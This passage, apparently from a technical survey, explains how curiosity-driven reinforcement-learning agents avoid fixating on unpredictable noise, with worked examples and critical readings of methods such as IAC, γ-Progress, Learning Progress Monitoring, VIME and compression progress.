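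The training loss has to push the network to predict the variance accurately. For a pixel with squared error e, the loss is roughly ½·e/σ̂² + (λ/2)·log σ̂². A larger σ̂² reduces the first term but increases the second. With λ = 1, the average loss is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error. At the television, the network therefore learns to predict a variance of 0.25, and with η = 1 the average reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

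However, the errors on a new puzzle box are also 0.25 at first, and the loss doesn't indicate that they will go away. If the network learns to expect these errors before it has learned the rule, the subtraction cancels the reward for the box too. The researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee that the method subtracts only noise. They also warn that the variance estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar inputs, which are the inputs a curious agent is supposed to look for.

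The method still worked well in tests. In a grid world with four or six rooms, one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. This made an agent that sought prediction error visit far fewer states, but barely affected the new agent. In the two games with random photographs, the new method did better than every alternative when the photographs were available, but RND and inverse-model features did better when they weren't, because the new method was predicting raw pixels.

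The extra output adds little computation, but the designer must choose both λ and η. In these two games the researchers set η to 2. If the model correctly predicts a variance of 0.25, static then earns −0.25 per step, which gives the agent an incentive to avoid noise rather than just ignore it. In *Bank Heist*, where they combined the method with inverse-model features, the agent stopped driving in and out and covered more of the maze, but scored poorly.

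### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues start with the example of someone who bets on a six, with the die hidden from her, and loses. She couldn't have predicted this, but if she knows the rules, she can work out afterwards that the die showed between one and five, which fully explains the loss. If she doesn't know the rules, the loss remains puzzling, and betting again might teach her something. The researchers therefore reward the agent for what its model can't explain in hindsight.

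After each step, a network called the generator looks at the old state x, the action a and the new state x′, and produces a list of numbers, z, that should contain whatever was down to chance. Another network, the reconstructor f, uses x, a and z to reproduce x′. The reward is, on average,

r_int = (1/λ)·‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖² + log[p(z | x, a) / p(z)]

Without the logarithm, the generator could copy x′ into z, so the reconstruction would be perfect everywhere and the agent would never receive a reward. The logarithm is zero on average only if z is independent of the state and the action, so z has to leave out anything the agent could have predicted from them. A third network, the critic, estimates the logarithm by comparing each z with those from other steps.

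z can encode the television's static without breaking the independence rule, even though the static appears only when the agent is facing the screen. It can be like a list of coin tosses made at every step, whether or not anyone is watching. The reconstructor learns to use the list when the agent faces the television and to ignore it elsewhere. The lights on the new puzzle box depend on which button the agent pressed, so z can't contain which lights will come on without breaking the rule, and the agent keeps receiving a reward until it has learned how the box works. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward falls to zero once learning is complete, provided that the networks can represent the world exactly.

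BYOL-Hindsight adds this reward to BYOL-Explore. It explored the whole small maze in all four conditions, though it took slightly longer with the random pixels. In *Montezuma's Revenge* with randomly repeated actions, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress without a task reward, while BYOL-Hindsight discovered most of the rooms. Without the repeated actions, the two agents found about the same number of rooms, so the added reward did not hurt exploration when there was little noise. The repeated actions still lowered BYOL-Hindsight's score by about three quarters, because they make the game harder to play as well as harder to predict.

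It also scored much better than BYOL-Explore in *Bank Heist*. In that game the trapped agent scored low, whereas the trapped agent of Mavor-Parker and colleagues scored high. The agents and training differed, but the contrast is another reason not to judge by score alone whether an agent has escaped the trap.

The generator and the critic are extra networks that have to train alongside the others, and neither works perfectly. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reconstruction error became very small but not zero, so some noise still earned a reward. Some predictable information also leaked into z. Even a small leak could matter in this game, because the room number determines most of what the agent will see. Leaks reduce the reward for things the agent could still learn. A critic setting that allowed more leakage seemed to weaken exploration when the agent had no task reward and the game had little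 randomness.

### Paying for changes in the error

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats the noisy-TV problem as a case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It suggests using the prediction error as a "potential". In the standard form of such a scheme, the agent receives γ times the new error minus the previous error:

r_int = γ·e_{t+1} − e_t

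Suppose the prediction error is 0.25 at the television and 0 in the rest of the building. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives a reward of 0.2475 for turning to the screen, −0.0025 for each further step of watching, and −0.25 for looking away. If it turns to the screen and watches forever, its discounted rewards sum to zero.

This stops the television from being a permanent source of reward, and it needs no estimate of the noise. But the rewards from everything else cancel in the same way. If the errors stay bounded, every course of action yields the same discounted total in the long run, determined only by the initial error. The reward can influence which actions an agent tries while it is learning a task, but without a task it gives the agent no lasting reason to prefer the puzzle box to an empty room.

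### Why noise still wins early on

The other fixes all try to separate reducible uncertainty from unlearnable noise, and that takes data. If the new box always responds to a button in the same way, a few presses may be enough to tell it from static. Weaker patterns take more presses to detect. If a button turns on a light 60% of the time, the agent needs about a hundred presses before its estimate is typically two standard errors above 50%.

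Images make this harder because the agent rarely sees exactly the same one twice. Its model has to learn which images show the same situation before it can detect that the situation leads to different outcomes. Disagreement between the models in an ensemble also takes time to fade. If each model averaged the values it had seen for a random dot, the variance of its prediction would be about 0.25/n after n frames, or 0.025 after ten frames and 0.0025 after a hundred. Large neural networks can take longer because each may fit accidental patterns in its own training frames.

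The agent also chooses its own data. It has to watch the television to learn that the television is random, and the reward encourages it to keep watching until it has learned this. A new source of noise can start the process again.

Hou and colleagues argue that most methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty need either strong assumptions about the environment or massive amounts of data. They repeated the digit test with the variance-subtraction method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, which took about 400 steps to reduce the rewards for predictable and random digits to zero. Until then it rewarded the random digits more, so an agent using it would have favoured them.

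More data also can't settle the question when the model isn't capable of learning a pattern. Several recent methods avoid that question by measuring whether the model is improving. Hou and colleagues reward a fall in prediction error and report that noise harms the performance of their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, less than that of earlier fixes. *Curiosity-Critic* rewards cumulative improvement in the model's predictions. Blad and colleagues measure how strongly each new observation affects the changes already under way in the model's parameters.

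## Measuring learning progress from falling error

An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error can earn only a limited amount from any one source. Suppose its error on the new puzzle box falls from 0.25 to 0.15, then to 0.05 and finally to 0. The rewards are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05, which add up to 0.25, the first error minus the last. The total would be the same whether the error fell in two steps or fifty. If the agent later forgets how the box works, its error rises and the rewards turn negative.

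The same limit applies to the television. Watching it forever was worth 25 to the agent that sought prediction error, but an agent that seeks learning progress can earn a total of only about 0.25 from its static, and only if the agent's model starts with confident guesses.

It is hard to measure how far the error has fallen. Schmidhuber's 1991 agent compared its estimated error just before and just after each update of the model. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, object that comparing errors before and after a single experience is sensitive to chance. The comparison also works only if the model learns slowly. A model that memorises every example predicts each one perfectly once it is stored, so the error on that example drops to zero whether or not there was a pattern to learn.

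Averaging the error over many steps reduces the effect of chance, but some early systems averaged over whatever the agent was doing. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) describes such a robot in front of television static. When the robot closes its eyes, it sees predictable blackness instead of an unpredictable picture, and its error falls sharply. The robot has learned nothing, but the fall counts as progress, so it keeps opening and closing its eyes. To avoid this, an agent has to compare its present error with its earlier error in similar situations, so it needs a way to decide which situations are similar.

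### Dividing experience into regions

Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), the method that Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner developed, sorts experiences into regions and measures progress separately in each. It works like this:

1. The agent stores every experience: what its sensors registered, what it did, and what its sensors registered next. At first, all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region holds more than a set number of experiences (50 in the 2004 version), the agent splits it at one value of one sensor or motor setting. It chooses the split that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible, as measured by their variance.
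3. Each region has its own predictor, which learns only from that region's experiences. In the experiments, the predictor finds the most similar stored experience and predicts the same outcome.
4. After each action, the agent adds the squared prediction error, E, to a list for the region where the action belongs. When a region splits, both halves inherit its list.
5. The agent computes the region's learning progress by subtracting the recent average error from an earlier average:

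LP = mean[E(t − τ), …, E(t − τ − n)] − mean[E(t), …, E(t − n)]

6. To choose its next action, the agent draws up a list of candidates, finds the region for each, and takes the action whose region has the highest learning progress. Now and then it acts at random instead. The 2007 paper gives the probability of this as 0.35 in one place and 0.15 in another.

Typically, τ was 15 and each average covered about 25 errors. If the recent average is 0.12 and the average from 15 actions earlier is 0.18, the learning progress is 0.06. The counter t advances only when the agent acts in that region. A robot that closes its eyes after watching static therefore compares its error with its error the last time its eyes were closed, and finds no progress.

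IAC assumes that an agent will keep learning in a region where its error has been falling. Oudeyer and colleagues also made their robots choose actions for the next reward only, so that the behaviour would reflect the progress measure and not the details of a planning method. A robot therefore won't pass through situations where it learns little to reach ones where it would learn more.

The first test of IAC used a simulated robot with two wheels and a loudspeaker. A toy in the same room reacted to the pitch of the robot's sounds, and the robot had to predict how far away the toy would be after each action. In one range of pitches, the toy jumped to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. In another, the toy stopped, and the distance depended on the speeds of the two wheels, so it was harder to learn to predict. In the third, the toy moved at random.

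At first, the robot made all sounds equally often. After about 250 actions, it concentrated on the sounds that brought the toy to it, and later it switched to the sounds that stopped the toy. It rarely made the sounds that set the toy moving at random.

A robot that acted at random learned the harder part faster at first, because it spent a third of its actions there from the beginning. In a typical run, the IAC robot turned to that part after about 3,000 actions and then overtook the random robot. Across 100 repetitions, IAC reached its final accuracy on the harder part about 2.6 times faster than random action, and its final error was slightly lower. A robot that sought the largest prediction errors fell behind because it spent its time on situations with nothing useful to learn.

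### A robot on a play mat

In the playground experiment, researchers put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash with its leg. The robot had three kinds of movement. Turning its head took two settings, left–right and up–down. Crouching and biting in the direction it was facing added a third setting for the depth of the crouch. Bashing used the two head settings plus the strength and angle of the leg movement.

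The robot had three yes-or-no sensors, which detected whether it saw a toy, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. It had no built-in knowledge of how its movements affected the sensors. Biting worked only when the robot was facing the toy it could bite, and the robot could detect a successful bash only if it was looking at the toy it had hit. Random movements rarely produced a successful bite or a bash that the robot could detect.

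Each action took about a second, and each experiment lasted nearly a day. In the run that the paper describes in most detail, the robot went through these stages:

1. It tried all its movements about equally often.
2. It stopped biting and bashing and only moved its head.
3. It bit in all directions.
4. It bashed without looking in any particular direction.
5. It looked around one of the toys, as the toy moved in and out of view.
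6. It bit towards the toy it could bite, and often succeeded.
7. It bashed the other toy, again often successfully.

Runs on the real robot differed in their details. To find out how typical this sequence was, the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a model of the play mat on them, and ran IAC 200 times in the resulting simulation. In 34% of the runs, the robot first concentrated on looking and then tried both biting and bashing in the wrong directions before it got them right. Most runs fitted this pattern if it did not have to begin with looking. Every run included a period of regular successful biting, and 78% included a period of regular successful bashing. In a few runs, the robot concentrated on bashing before biting, or bashed successfully before concentrating on anything else.

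The robot usually progresses from looking, which has two settings to control, to biting, which has three, and then to bashing, which has four. We would expect this order if errors fall sooner for simpler movements and the robot chooses movements whose errors are falling. Nobody programmed the order or rewarded the robot for biting a toy, but the designers chose the three movements, stuck easily visible markers on the toys and reduced the sensors to three yes-or-no signals. The experiment also had no comparison robot with a different curiosity reward, so it can't show that only learning progress produces such stages.

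IAC splits experience by the value of one variable at a time, which is manageable with five motor settings and three sensors. With a camera image, a split would have to use the brightness of a single pixel, which reveals little about what the agent is looking at. The researchers described their robots' sensory world as rather simple and left richer representations to future work.

### Replacing a count with a measurement

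Learning progress can also replace the visit counts in agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it. R-MAX, a well-known method that uses such counts, treats an action in a given state as unknown until the agent has tried it a fixed number of times, and plans as if everything unknown led to the highest possible reward. This stops the agent from watching static forever, provided it counts "in front of the television" as one state. But the threshold is the same for every action in every state. If it is 20, the agent will press a button 20 times even if two presses are enough to learn what it does. It will also stop after 20 presses if the button has a weak pattern that takes a hundred to detect.

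In *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (2012), Lopes, Lang and colleagues modify such methods so that exploration depends on how accurate the model has been and how much it is improving. For example, an agent could estimate the improvement by fitting its model with and without its latest observations and comparing how well the two versions predict. They also apply the idea to Bayesian exploration methods, which start from an assumption about how the world probably behaves.

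In experiments, the new measures were robust when the original methods' assumptions were wrong and when the environment changed over time. If someone rewires a button after the twentieth press, R-MAX still treats it as known, but an agent that measures its own accuracy can detect the change on the next press.

### Comparing the model with an older copy

An agent with a neural network as its world model can measure progress without dividing experience into regions. It can keep an older copy of the model, give both versions the same observation and compare their errors. Because the comparison uses a single observation, the agent does not need to search its memory for similar situations.

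In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) start from an ideal reward for an observation, which is how much learning from it reduces the model's average error on everything the agent ought to be able to predict. If L(θ) is this average error for a model with parameters θ, and learning from the observation changes the parameters to θ′, the reward is L(θ) − L(θ′). An agent can't calculate this at every step because it would have to test the model on a huge range of situations, many of which it has never encountered.

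Kim and colleagues therefore measure the improvement only on what the agent has just observed, x:

r_int = L(θ_old, x) − L(θ_new, x)

This approximation ignores any effect that learning about x has on other predictions and uses past improvement to estimate future improvement.

The result depends on the age of the older copy. An earlier version of the method, δ-Progress, uses the model from δ updates ago. If δ is small, the two models are almost the same and the agent may give up on something that is hard to learn, while a large δ may keep rewarding the agent for progress that ended long ago. The agent also has to store every version in between, so Kim and colleagues found values of δ above three impractical.

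Their own method, γ-Progress, stores only one older copy and moves it slightly towards the current model after every update:

θ_old ← γ·θ_old + (1 − γ)·θ_new

Here γ is 0.9995 and is unrelated to the discount factor. The older copy is effectively an average of past models that lags about 2,000 updates behind. If one of the current model's parameters jumped from 0 to 1 and stayed there, the same parameter in the older copy would reach about 0.63 after 2,000 updates.

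At the television, both models eventually predict 0.5 for every dot and make the same errors, so the reward is zero. On the new puzzle box, the current model keeps predicting better than the older copy for a while after it has learned the rule. The reward therefore doesn't disappear too early, but it continues after the agent has stopped learning.

The researchers tested this in a simulated room. The agent stood in the middle and could only turn, so it had to choose which of four corners to watch. In the mixed version, one corner had a ball that never moved, a second had a ball that went back and forth, and a third had a ball that moved at random. The fourth imitated living things, such as one ball chasing another or a ball that hid when the agent looked at it. There were eight variants of this lifelike behaviour. In the noisy version, balls moved at random in three corners and only the fourth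 had lifelike behaviour.

The table compares five rewards. Performance is the inverse of the world model's final error, relative to an agent that turned at random, so a value of 2 means roughly half that agent's error. An agent counts as fixated if it watched the random balls much more than the randomly turning agent did, and as indifferent if it showed no clear preference for the lifelike balls.

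| Reward | Performance, mixed room | Performance, noisy room | Fixated on noise | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| δ-Progress, with δ = 1 | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

With γ-Progress, the agent typically watched the lifelike balls a lot early on and less once it could predict them. The disagreement reward failed because its models did not converge on a common prediction for the random balls, although they had converged in the digit test of Pathak and colleagues. However, Kim and colleagues used only three models in the ensemble, again because of limited memory.

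The advantage over prediction error is large and consistent, but the exact figures are uncertain. The standard errors on 7.83 and 13.79 are 3.57 and 5.29, and the published plots use only the best five of ten runs, so they leave out some of the failures. The agent also received the exact positions of the balls it could see and started with information about which balls affected one another, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works on camera images.

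The comparison between γ-Progress and δ-Progress is of limited use because the difference in results may come mostly from the lag. δ-Progress compared models a single update apart, while γ-Progress had a lag of about 2,000 updates. A designer could also save one copy of the model every 2,000 updates and compare the current model with that copy, which would need no more memory than γ-Progress. The lag would then vary between zero and 2,000 updates, and the experiment does not show how much that would matter.

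### Predicting the previous model's error

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), Hou and colleagues' method, uses a second network, the error model, to estimate how large the world model's error used to be in a given situation, instead of keeping an older copy of the world model. This is close to Schmidhuber's confidence module, but LPM compares its estimate with the error the agent has just made, whereas Schmidhuber's agent compared two estimates.

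LPM measures error on a logarithmic scale. If the world model has been through τ updates and predicts ô when the agent actually observes o′, its log error is

ε^(τ) = log[(1/D)·‖o′ − ô‖²]

where D is the number of values in the observation. The agent then repeats the following steps:

1. It observes o, takes action a and observes o′.
2. It calculates the current world model's log error, ε^(τ).
3. It stores o, a and o′ in a large memory for training the world model. It also stores o, a and the log error in a short queue, which drops its oldest entry when it is full.
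4. The error model, g, estimates from o and a what the log error was before the latest update. The intrinsic reward is

r_int = g(o, a) − ε^(τ)

or zero if the queue isn't full yet.

5. The agent adds β·r_int to the task reward and updates its policy with any standard learning algorithm.
6. After every N steps, it trains the world model on the large memory and the error model on the queue. The errors in the queue all date from before this update, so the error model learns how well the world model used to predict.

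The logarithm makes the reward depend on proportional improvement. A fall in error from 0.25 to 0.20 gives a reward of about 0.22, and so does a fall from 0.0025 to 0.0020. This helps when errors differ greatly in size between situations, but it changes when the reward runs out. If the error on the puzzle box halves every ten steps, the ordinary difference in error shrinks too, but the logarithmic reward stays at about 0.07 per step as long as the halving continues, so the total is no longer limited to 0.25. A mastered box stops giving a reward only when its error levels off, which happens in practice because networks don't become perfectly accurate.

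The error model also doesn't always describe the world model as it was just before the latest update. In one test, Hou and colleagues updated both networks after every step and used a queue of 100 entries. The queue then held errors from up to 100 successive versions of the world model, so the error model learned something like their average. This made LPM more similar to γ-Progress, which uses a slowly changing older copy of the world model, than LPM's definition suggests.

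### What the theorem guarantees

Hou and colleagues justify the reward by relating it to information gain, the change in the agent's beliefs that an observation causes. For the case where noise is independent from one observation to the next and follows a bell curve, they prove that

r ≥ IG/c

where IG is the information gain and c is half the number of observations. They also prove that, under a further condition on the model, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. From this they conclude that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain.

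But the theorem doesn't establish a monotone relation, in which more information always brings more reward. It guarantees a minimum reward when the agent gains a lot of information, but sets no upper limit on the reward when the agent gains little.

For example, suppose an agent considers two models of its world, gives model A a probability of 10% and model B 90%, and then makes 100 observations, so that c = 50. In one case, the observations strongly favour B, and A's mean squared error is about 2.7 times B's. The agent already thought B was probably right, so it gains only 0.15 bits, and the reward in the theorem is 0.10. In another case, the observations slightly favour A, and B's error is about 10.5% larger than A's. Over 100 observations, this raises the probability of A from 10% to 94%, a gain of 2.8 bits, but the reward is 0.09. Both cases satisfy the theorem, but the agent gets a larger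 reward in the first case, where it learns less.

The reward in the theorem also differs slightly from the one LPM calculates. The first term of the theorem's reward averages the error over all the models the agent considered possible beforehand, weighted by their probabilities, while LPM uses one network to estimate the past errors of a single world model.

A second theorem is meant to show that the agent needs this average, and hence the error model. According to Hou and colleagues, comparing the new model with a single earlier one could give a negative reward even though the agent had gained information. Their proof requires the earlier model to fit the new data better than the new model does. But elsewhere they assume that the new model fits the data best, which rules out such an earlier model. Saving a copy of the earlier model also has an advantage, because chance then affects both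 errors alike and largely cancels, whereas in LPM it cancels only on average. The case for the error model therefore depends on experiments, and Hou and colleagues don't report one that replaces it with a saved copy.

### How LPM performed

In the digit test, LPM's rewards for predictable and random digits both reached zero after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for variance subtraction. Hou and colleagues also tested EDT, a method that rewards an agent for reaching states far in time from those it has visited in the same episode. EDT gave higher rewards for random digits than for predictable ones throughout the test.

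During those 150 steps, LPM gave similar rewards for predictable and random digits. This makes sense because the model can reduce its error on random digits for a while by learning to predict a blurred average of them. An agent would have had little reason to prefer either kind of digit, whereas with variance subtraction it would have preferred the random ones.

The second test used a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. In one noisy version, a wall of the middle room showed random pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to do nothing. LPM explored the most in both, visiting 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, averaged over ten runs.

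LPM had the highest average coverage over the three versions of the maze, with 1,347.6 places, 7.6% more than the next method. Hou and colleagues write that it had the highest coverage in all the environments, but without noise EDT was slightly ahead, with 1,276.1 places to LPM's 1,269 or so, judging from LPM's overall average. LPM therefore explored more with noise than without, which is surprising for a method meant to ignore noise. Differences of this size may owe a good deal to chance, and the 7.6% lead is not much larger.

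LPM's weakness when there is no noise is clearer in *MountainCar*, where an agent has to rock a car back and forth to get out of a valley. The researchers placed three rewards at random and measured the share of possible combinations of position and speed that each agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent could also choose an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

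| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| ICM's inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| EME, a bonus that depends on the distance between states | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Variance subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |

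LPM's performance fell the least when the researchers added noise, but it ranked fifth of the seven methods without noise. In the noisy version, it led disagreement by six percentage points, with five runs per method. LPM's results there varied by about 15 points and disagreement's by five, so their order could easily change with more runs. Judging by this test, disagreement is the better choice for an environment known to contain little noise, while LPM is safer if the agent can trigger noise itself.

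In Atari games with task rewards, LPM had the highest score in four of six comparisons. The noise was again a random photograph shown when the agent did nothing. With noise, LPM's score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME had the best score in *Space Invaders* without noise but lost its entire score with noise. In a small grid world where the agent could die in lava, LPM did about as well as ICM, and both did much better than the other methods.

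In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the LPM reward gradually declined as the agent became familiar with the places it could reach. After about 20 million steps, the agent entered a part of the game it had not seen before, the reward rose sharply, and the agent began scoring points there. RND took 40 to 50 million steps to reach comparable scores. LPM was therefore faster at the start, but Hou and colleagues stopped their experiment long before RND reached its best-known scores.

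## Measuring learning from changes inside the model

Learning Progress Monitoring and γ-Progress use a fall in error as the sign that a model is learning. But a model can learn while its error stays level or rises, and an agent that looks only at the error may then give up too early. Other rewards measure changes in the agent's beliefs or in the parameters of its world model.

### Learning that the error doesn't show

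Blad and colleagues describe two ways in which error can fail to track learning. In the first, the error reaches a plateau and then drops abruptly. Their example is "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly does well on those too. Suppose the error on the puzzle box stays at 0.25 for 2,000 button presses while the network forms the features it needs, and then falls to 0 over the next 50. An agent rewarded for learning progress gets no reward for the first 2,000 presses, so it will probably have left the box before the error falls.

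In the second, the error rises for a while because the model is reorganising what it has learned. Children often say "went" correctly, switch to "goed" once they learn the past-tense rule, and later return to "went". Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, found a similar pattern in simulated robots that learned to carry out commands. They swapped the meanings of two commands, so that a robot told to watch the magenta pillar had to go near the green pole, and vice versa. In nine of ten robots, success on these two commands rose, fell and recovered to a higher level than before. When the commands kept their normal meanings, success rose steadily in all ten.

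Halfway through training, one robot's network represented "watch magenta pillar" much like the other "watch" commands, even though this command had a different meaning. By the end, it represented the command like the "be near" commands. A reward for improving at the swapped commands would have been negative in the middle of training, while the robots were learning what the verbs usually mean.

Changes inside a model are imperfect evidence of learning too. Blad and colleagues point out that a model can form structure that never helps with any task.

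### Information gain in numbers

If an agent gives hypothesis h a probability of p_old(h) before an observation and p_new(h) after it, its information gain is

IG = Σ p_new(h)·log₂[p_new(h)/p_old(h)]

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones, in bits. It is zero if the beliefs don't change, and it is never negative.

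Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90% of the time. If it sees heads, the probability that the coin is biased rises from 50% to 64%, and the agent gains 0.06 bits of information. If it sees tails, the probability falls to 17%, and it gains 0.35 bits.

If the coin is in fact biased, tails makes the agent's beliefs less accurate, yet the agent gets almost six times as much reward for it as for heads. Information gain measures how far beliefs move, whether or not they move towards the truth. It can therefore stay positive while the error is rising, but this means the agent is sometimes rewarded for being misled.

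The reward shrinks toward zero as the agent collects more tosses. Once it is 99% sure that the coin is fair, another toss gives it less than 0.01 bits of reward. The squared error of its predictions is still about 0.25, so an agent that seeks prediction error would keep tossing the coin.

The agent can also estimate the gain before it acts. It expects heads with a probability of 0.7, so the expected gain from the first toss is 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.35, or about 0.15 bits. This average equals the mutual information between the outcome and the hypothesis, a standard measure of how much can be learned about one from the other. The two are equal only when the average uses the agent's own probabilities for heads and tails. With the true probabilities, the average would be 0.09 bits for a biased coin and 0.20 for a fair one, but the agent doesn't yet know which coin it has.

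### VIME

With two hypotheses, the agent can update its beliefs exactly. With a neural network as its world model, every possible setting of thousands of parameters is a hypothesis, and exact updating is impractical. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, approximate it with a Bayesian neural network, which stores a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each parameter instead of a single value. A large σ means that the agent is unsure what the parameter should be. VIME, short for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, works like this:

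1. The agent acts, observes the result and stores the experience in a memory.
2. It calculates how the means and standard deviations would change if it took one training step on this experience alone.
3. It calculates the KL divergence between the changed beliefs and the current ones, and divides it by a typical value from recent attempts.
4. It multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the task reward.
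5. At regular intervals, it trains the network on random samples from the memory and updates its policy.

If an update moves a parameter's mean from μ to μ′ and leaves σ unchanged, that parameter contributes (μ′ − μ)²/(2σ²) to the divergence. A shift of 0.1 contributes 0.02 if σ is 0.5, but 0.5 if σ is 0.1, because a smaller σ represents a more confident belief, which takes more information to change. Parameters with a smaller σ also move less, so in VIME's approximation the means contribute an amount proportional to Σσᵢ²gᵢ², where the gradient gᵢ measures how strongly the new experience pushes on parameter i.

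When the agent watches the television, each new picture still produces large gradients, so the reward can fade only if σ shrinks as the agent collects data. Dividing the reward by its recent values partly undoes this fading, as it does with prediction errors. Houthooft and colleagues used this division to emphasise differences between experiences.

The tests of VIME used simulated control tasks that rewarded the agent only for success, such as getting a car out of a valley, swinging a pole upright or making a two-legged "cheetah" run forward more than five units. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never succeeded, and agents rewarded for prediction error also did badly. VIME succeeded in most cases. On a harder task, in which a swimming robot had to collect apples and avoid bombs, VIME learned coordinated movements before it had received any task reward.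 Better exploration was unnecessary in a task where ordinary learning already found the best solution.

These tasks had no television or other deliberate source of noise. The results support information gain as a guide to exploration, but they don't test its main theoretical advantage over prediction error.

### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about its state

VIME rewards changes in beliefs about how the world works. The robots of Tinker and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Science Advances* in July 2026, received a reward for changes in beliefs about the current situation. The total reward at each step was

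r = r_ext + η·KL(q ‖ p) + α·H

Here p is the robot's belief about its situation just before an observation, q is its belief just afterwards, and KL is the divergence between them. Both beliefs are probability distributions over a list of numbers describing the situation. H is the entropy of the policy, which rewards varied movements. η and α are weights.

Herald Business reported that the curiosity term gave the robots points when their predictions were wrong, and more points for more unexpected outcomes. Digital Trends wrote that the robots earned a reward for meeting something that challenged their understanding. This is closer to the formula, which rewards a change in belief rather than a prediction error. A flickering pixel can cause a prediction error at every step without changing the robot's belief about where anything is.

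However, a reward for learning about the current state doesn't have to run out. Suppose a robot repeatedly tosses a fair coin onto a table and looks at it. The robot learns one bit about the current state with every toss, even after it has learned everything about the coin's bias.

Static should hold the robot's attention less well than the coin. Training pushes p and q close together unless the difference between them helps the network predict the next observation. Seeing one picture of static doesn't help it predict the next, but seeing how the coin landed does, because the coin will still be there at the next step.

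The robot in the study resembled a small truck with a crane arm, a 16 × 16 pixel camera and touch sensors. Each of the 180 possible commands, such as "push left magenta dumbbell", combined one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five objects. The researchers trained ten robots on 60 of these commands and tested them on the other 120. Whenever a robot achieved any goal, even the wrong one, a "tutor" named what it had done.

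After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with the curiosity term carried out 85.1% of the commands they had not been trained on, compared with 41% for robots without it. Robots without the term reached 80.8% after 120,000 rounds, which closed most of the gap. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the training needed.

Robots that were curious about sight, touch and arm position, but not about the tutor's words, did better than robots without curiosity but worse than robots that were also curious about the words. The tutor spoke only when a robot achieved something, so curiosity about its words may have worked partly as a reward for completing any goal. The study didn't compare belief change with prediction error or learning progress, so it can't show that the choice of curiosity reward mattered. Vocabulary also had a large effect. With four verbs, four colours and three objects, even robots with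 curiosity had a success rate of only 29% on untrained commands.

### Saving bits on the past

Compression progress, which Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes as a general account of curiosity, measures how much a new model improves the agent's description of everything it has observed so far. The agent stores its whole history and keeps trying to compress it. If C(history; model) is the number of bits needed to encode the history with a given model, the reward is

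r_int = C(history; old model) − C(history; new model)

Prediction helps compression because an efficient code gives short descriptions to likely events. An event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Suppose the agent has recorded 1,000 tosses of the biased coin. If its model treats heads and tails as equally likely, each toss takes one bit, so the record takes 1,000 bits. Once the model has learned that heads comes up 90% of the time, heads takes 0.15 bits and tails 3.32, and the record shrinks to about 469 bits. The agent earns a reward of about 531, even though it can't predict individual tosses with certainty.

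Once the agent had learned the new puzzle box's rule, it could store a record of a thousand lights in little more than the bits needed to write down that rule. A thousand dots of static would still take 1,000 bits, and a recording of a dark room takes almost none to begin with, so the agent can't make progress on either.

Because both models encode the same history, a robot can't earn a reward just by closing its eyes in front of the television. That history includes old experiences, so in Schmidhuber's example, an agent that learns Newton's law of gravity earns a reward for every falling apple it has already recorded. If learning one thing makes the model forget another, the extra bits needed to encode what it forgot reduce the reward.

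This helps with some temporary rises in error. If a general rule makes two exceptional commands harder to encode but a hundred ordinary ones easier, the agent can still make progress overall. It doesn't help with plateaus, because the agent gets no reward until the model encodes the data in fewer bits.

Schmidhuber argues that an agent could realistically store everything, estimating that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. But re-encoding the whole history after every change to the model takes a lot of computation, and he lists less demanding ways of measuring progress as future work. No general method can find the shortest description of arbitrary data. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but they look random to a program that only collects statistics. An agent might also earn a reward by encrypting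 simple data and later giving itself the key.

Houthooft and colleagues show that compression progress and information gain are closely related. If the agent updates its beliefs exactly and the code length includes the bits needed to describe the model, compression progress equals the KL divergence with the old and new beliefs exchanged. For the first coin toss, this gives 0.06 bits for heads, the same as before, but 0.42 instead of 0.35 for tails. The two measures nearly agree when beliefs change little, and they found no significant difference between the measures in their experiments.

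### Rewarding changes in the weights

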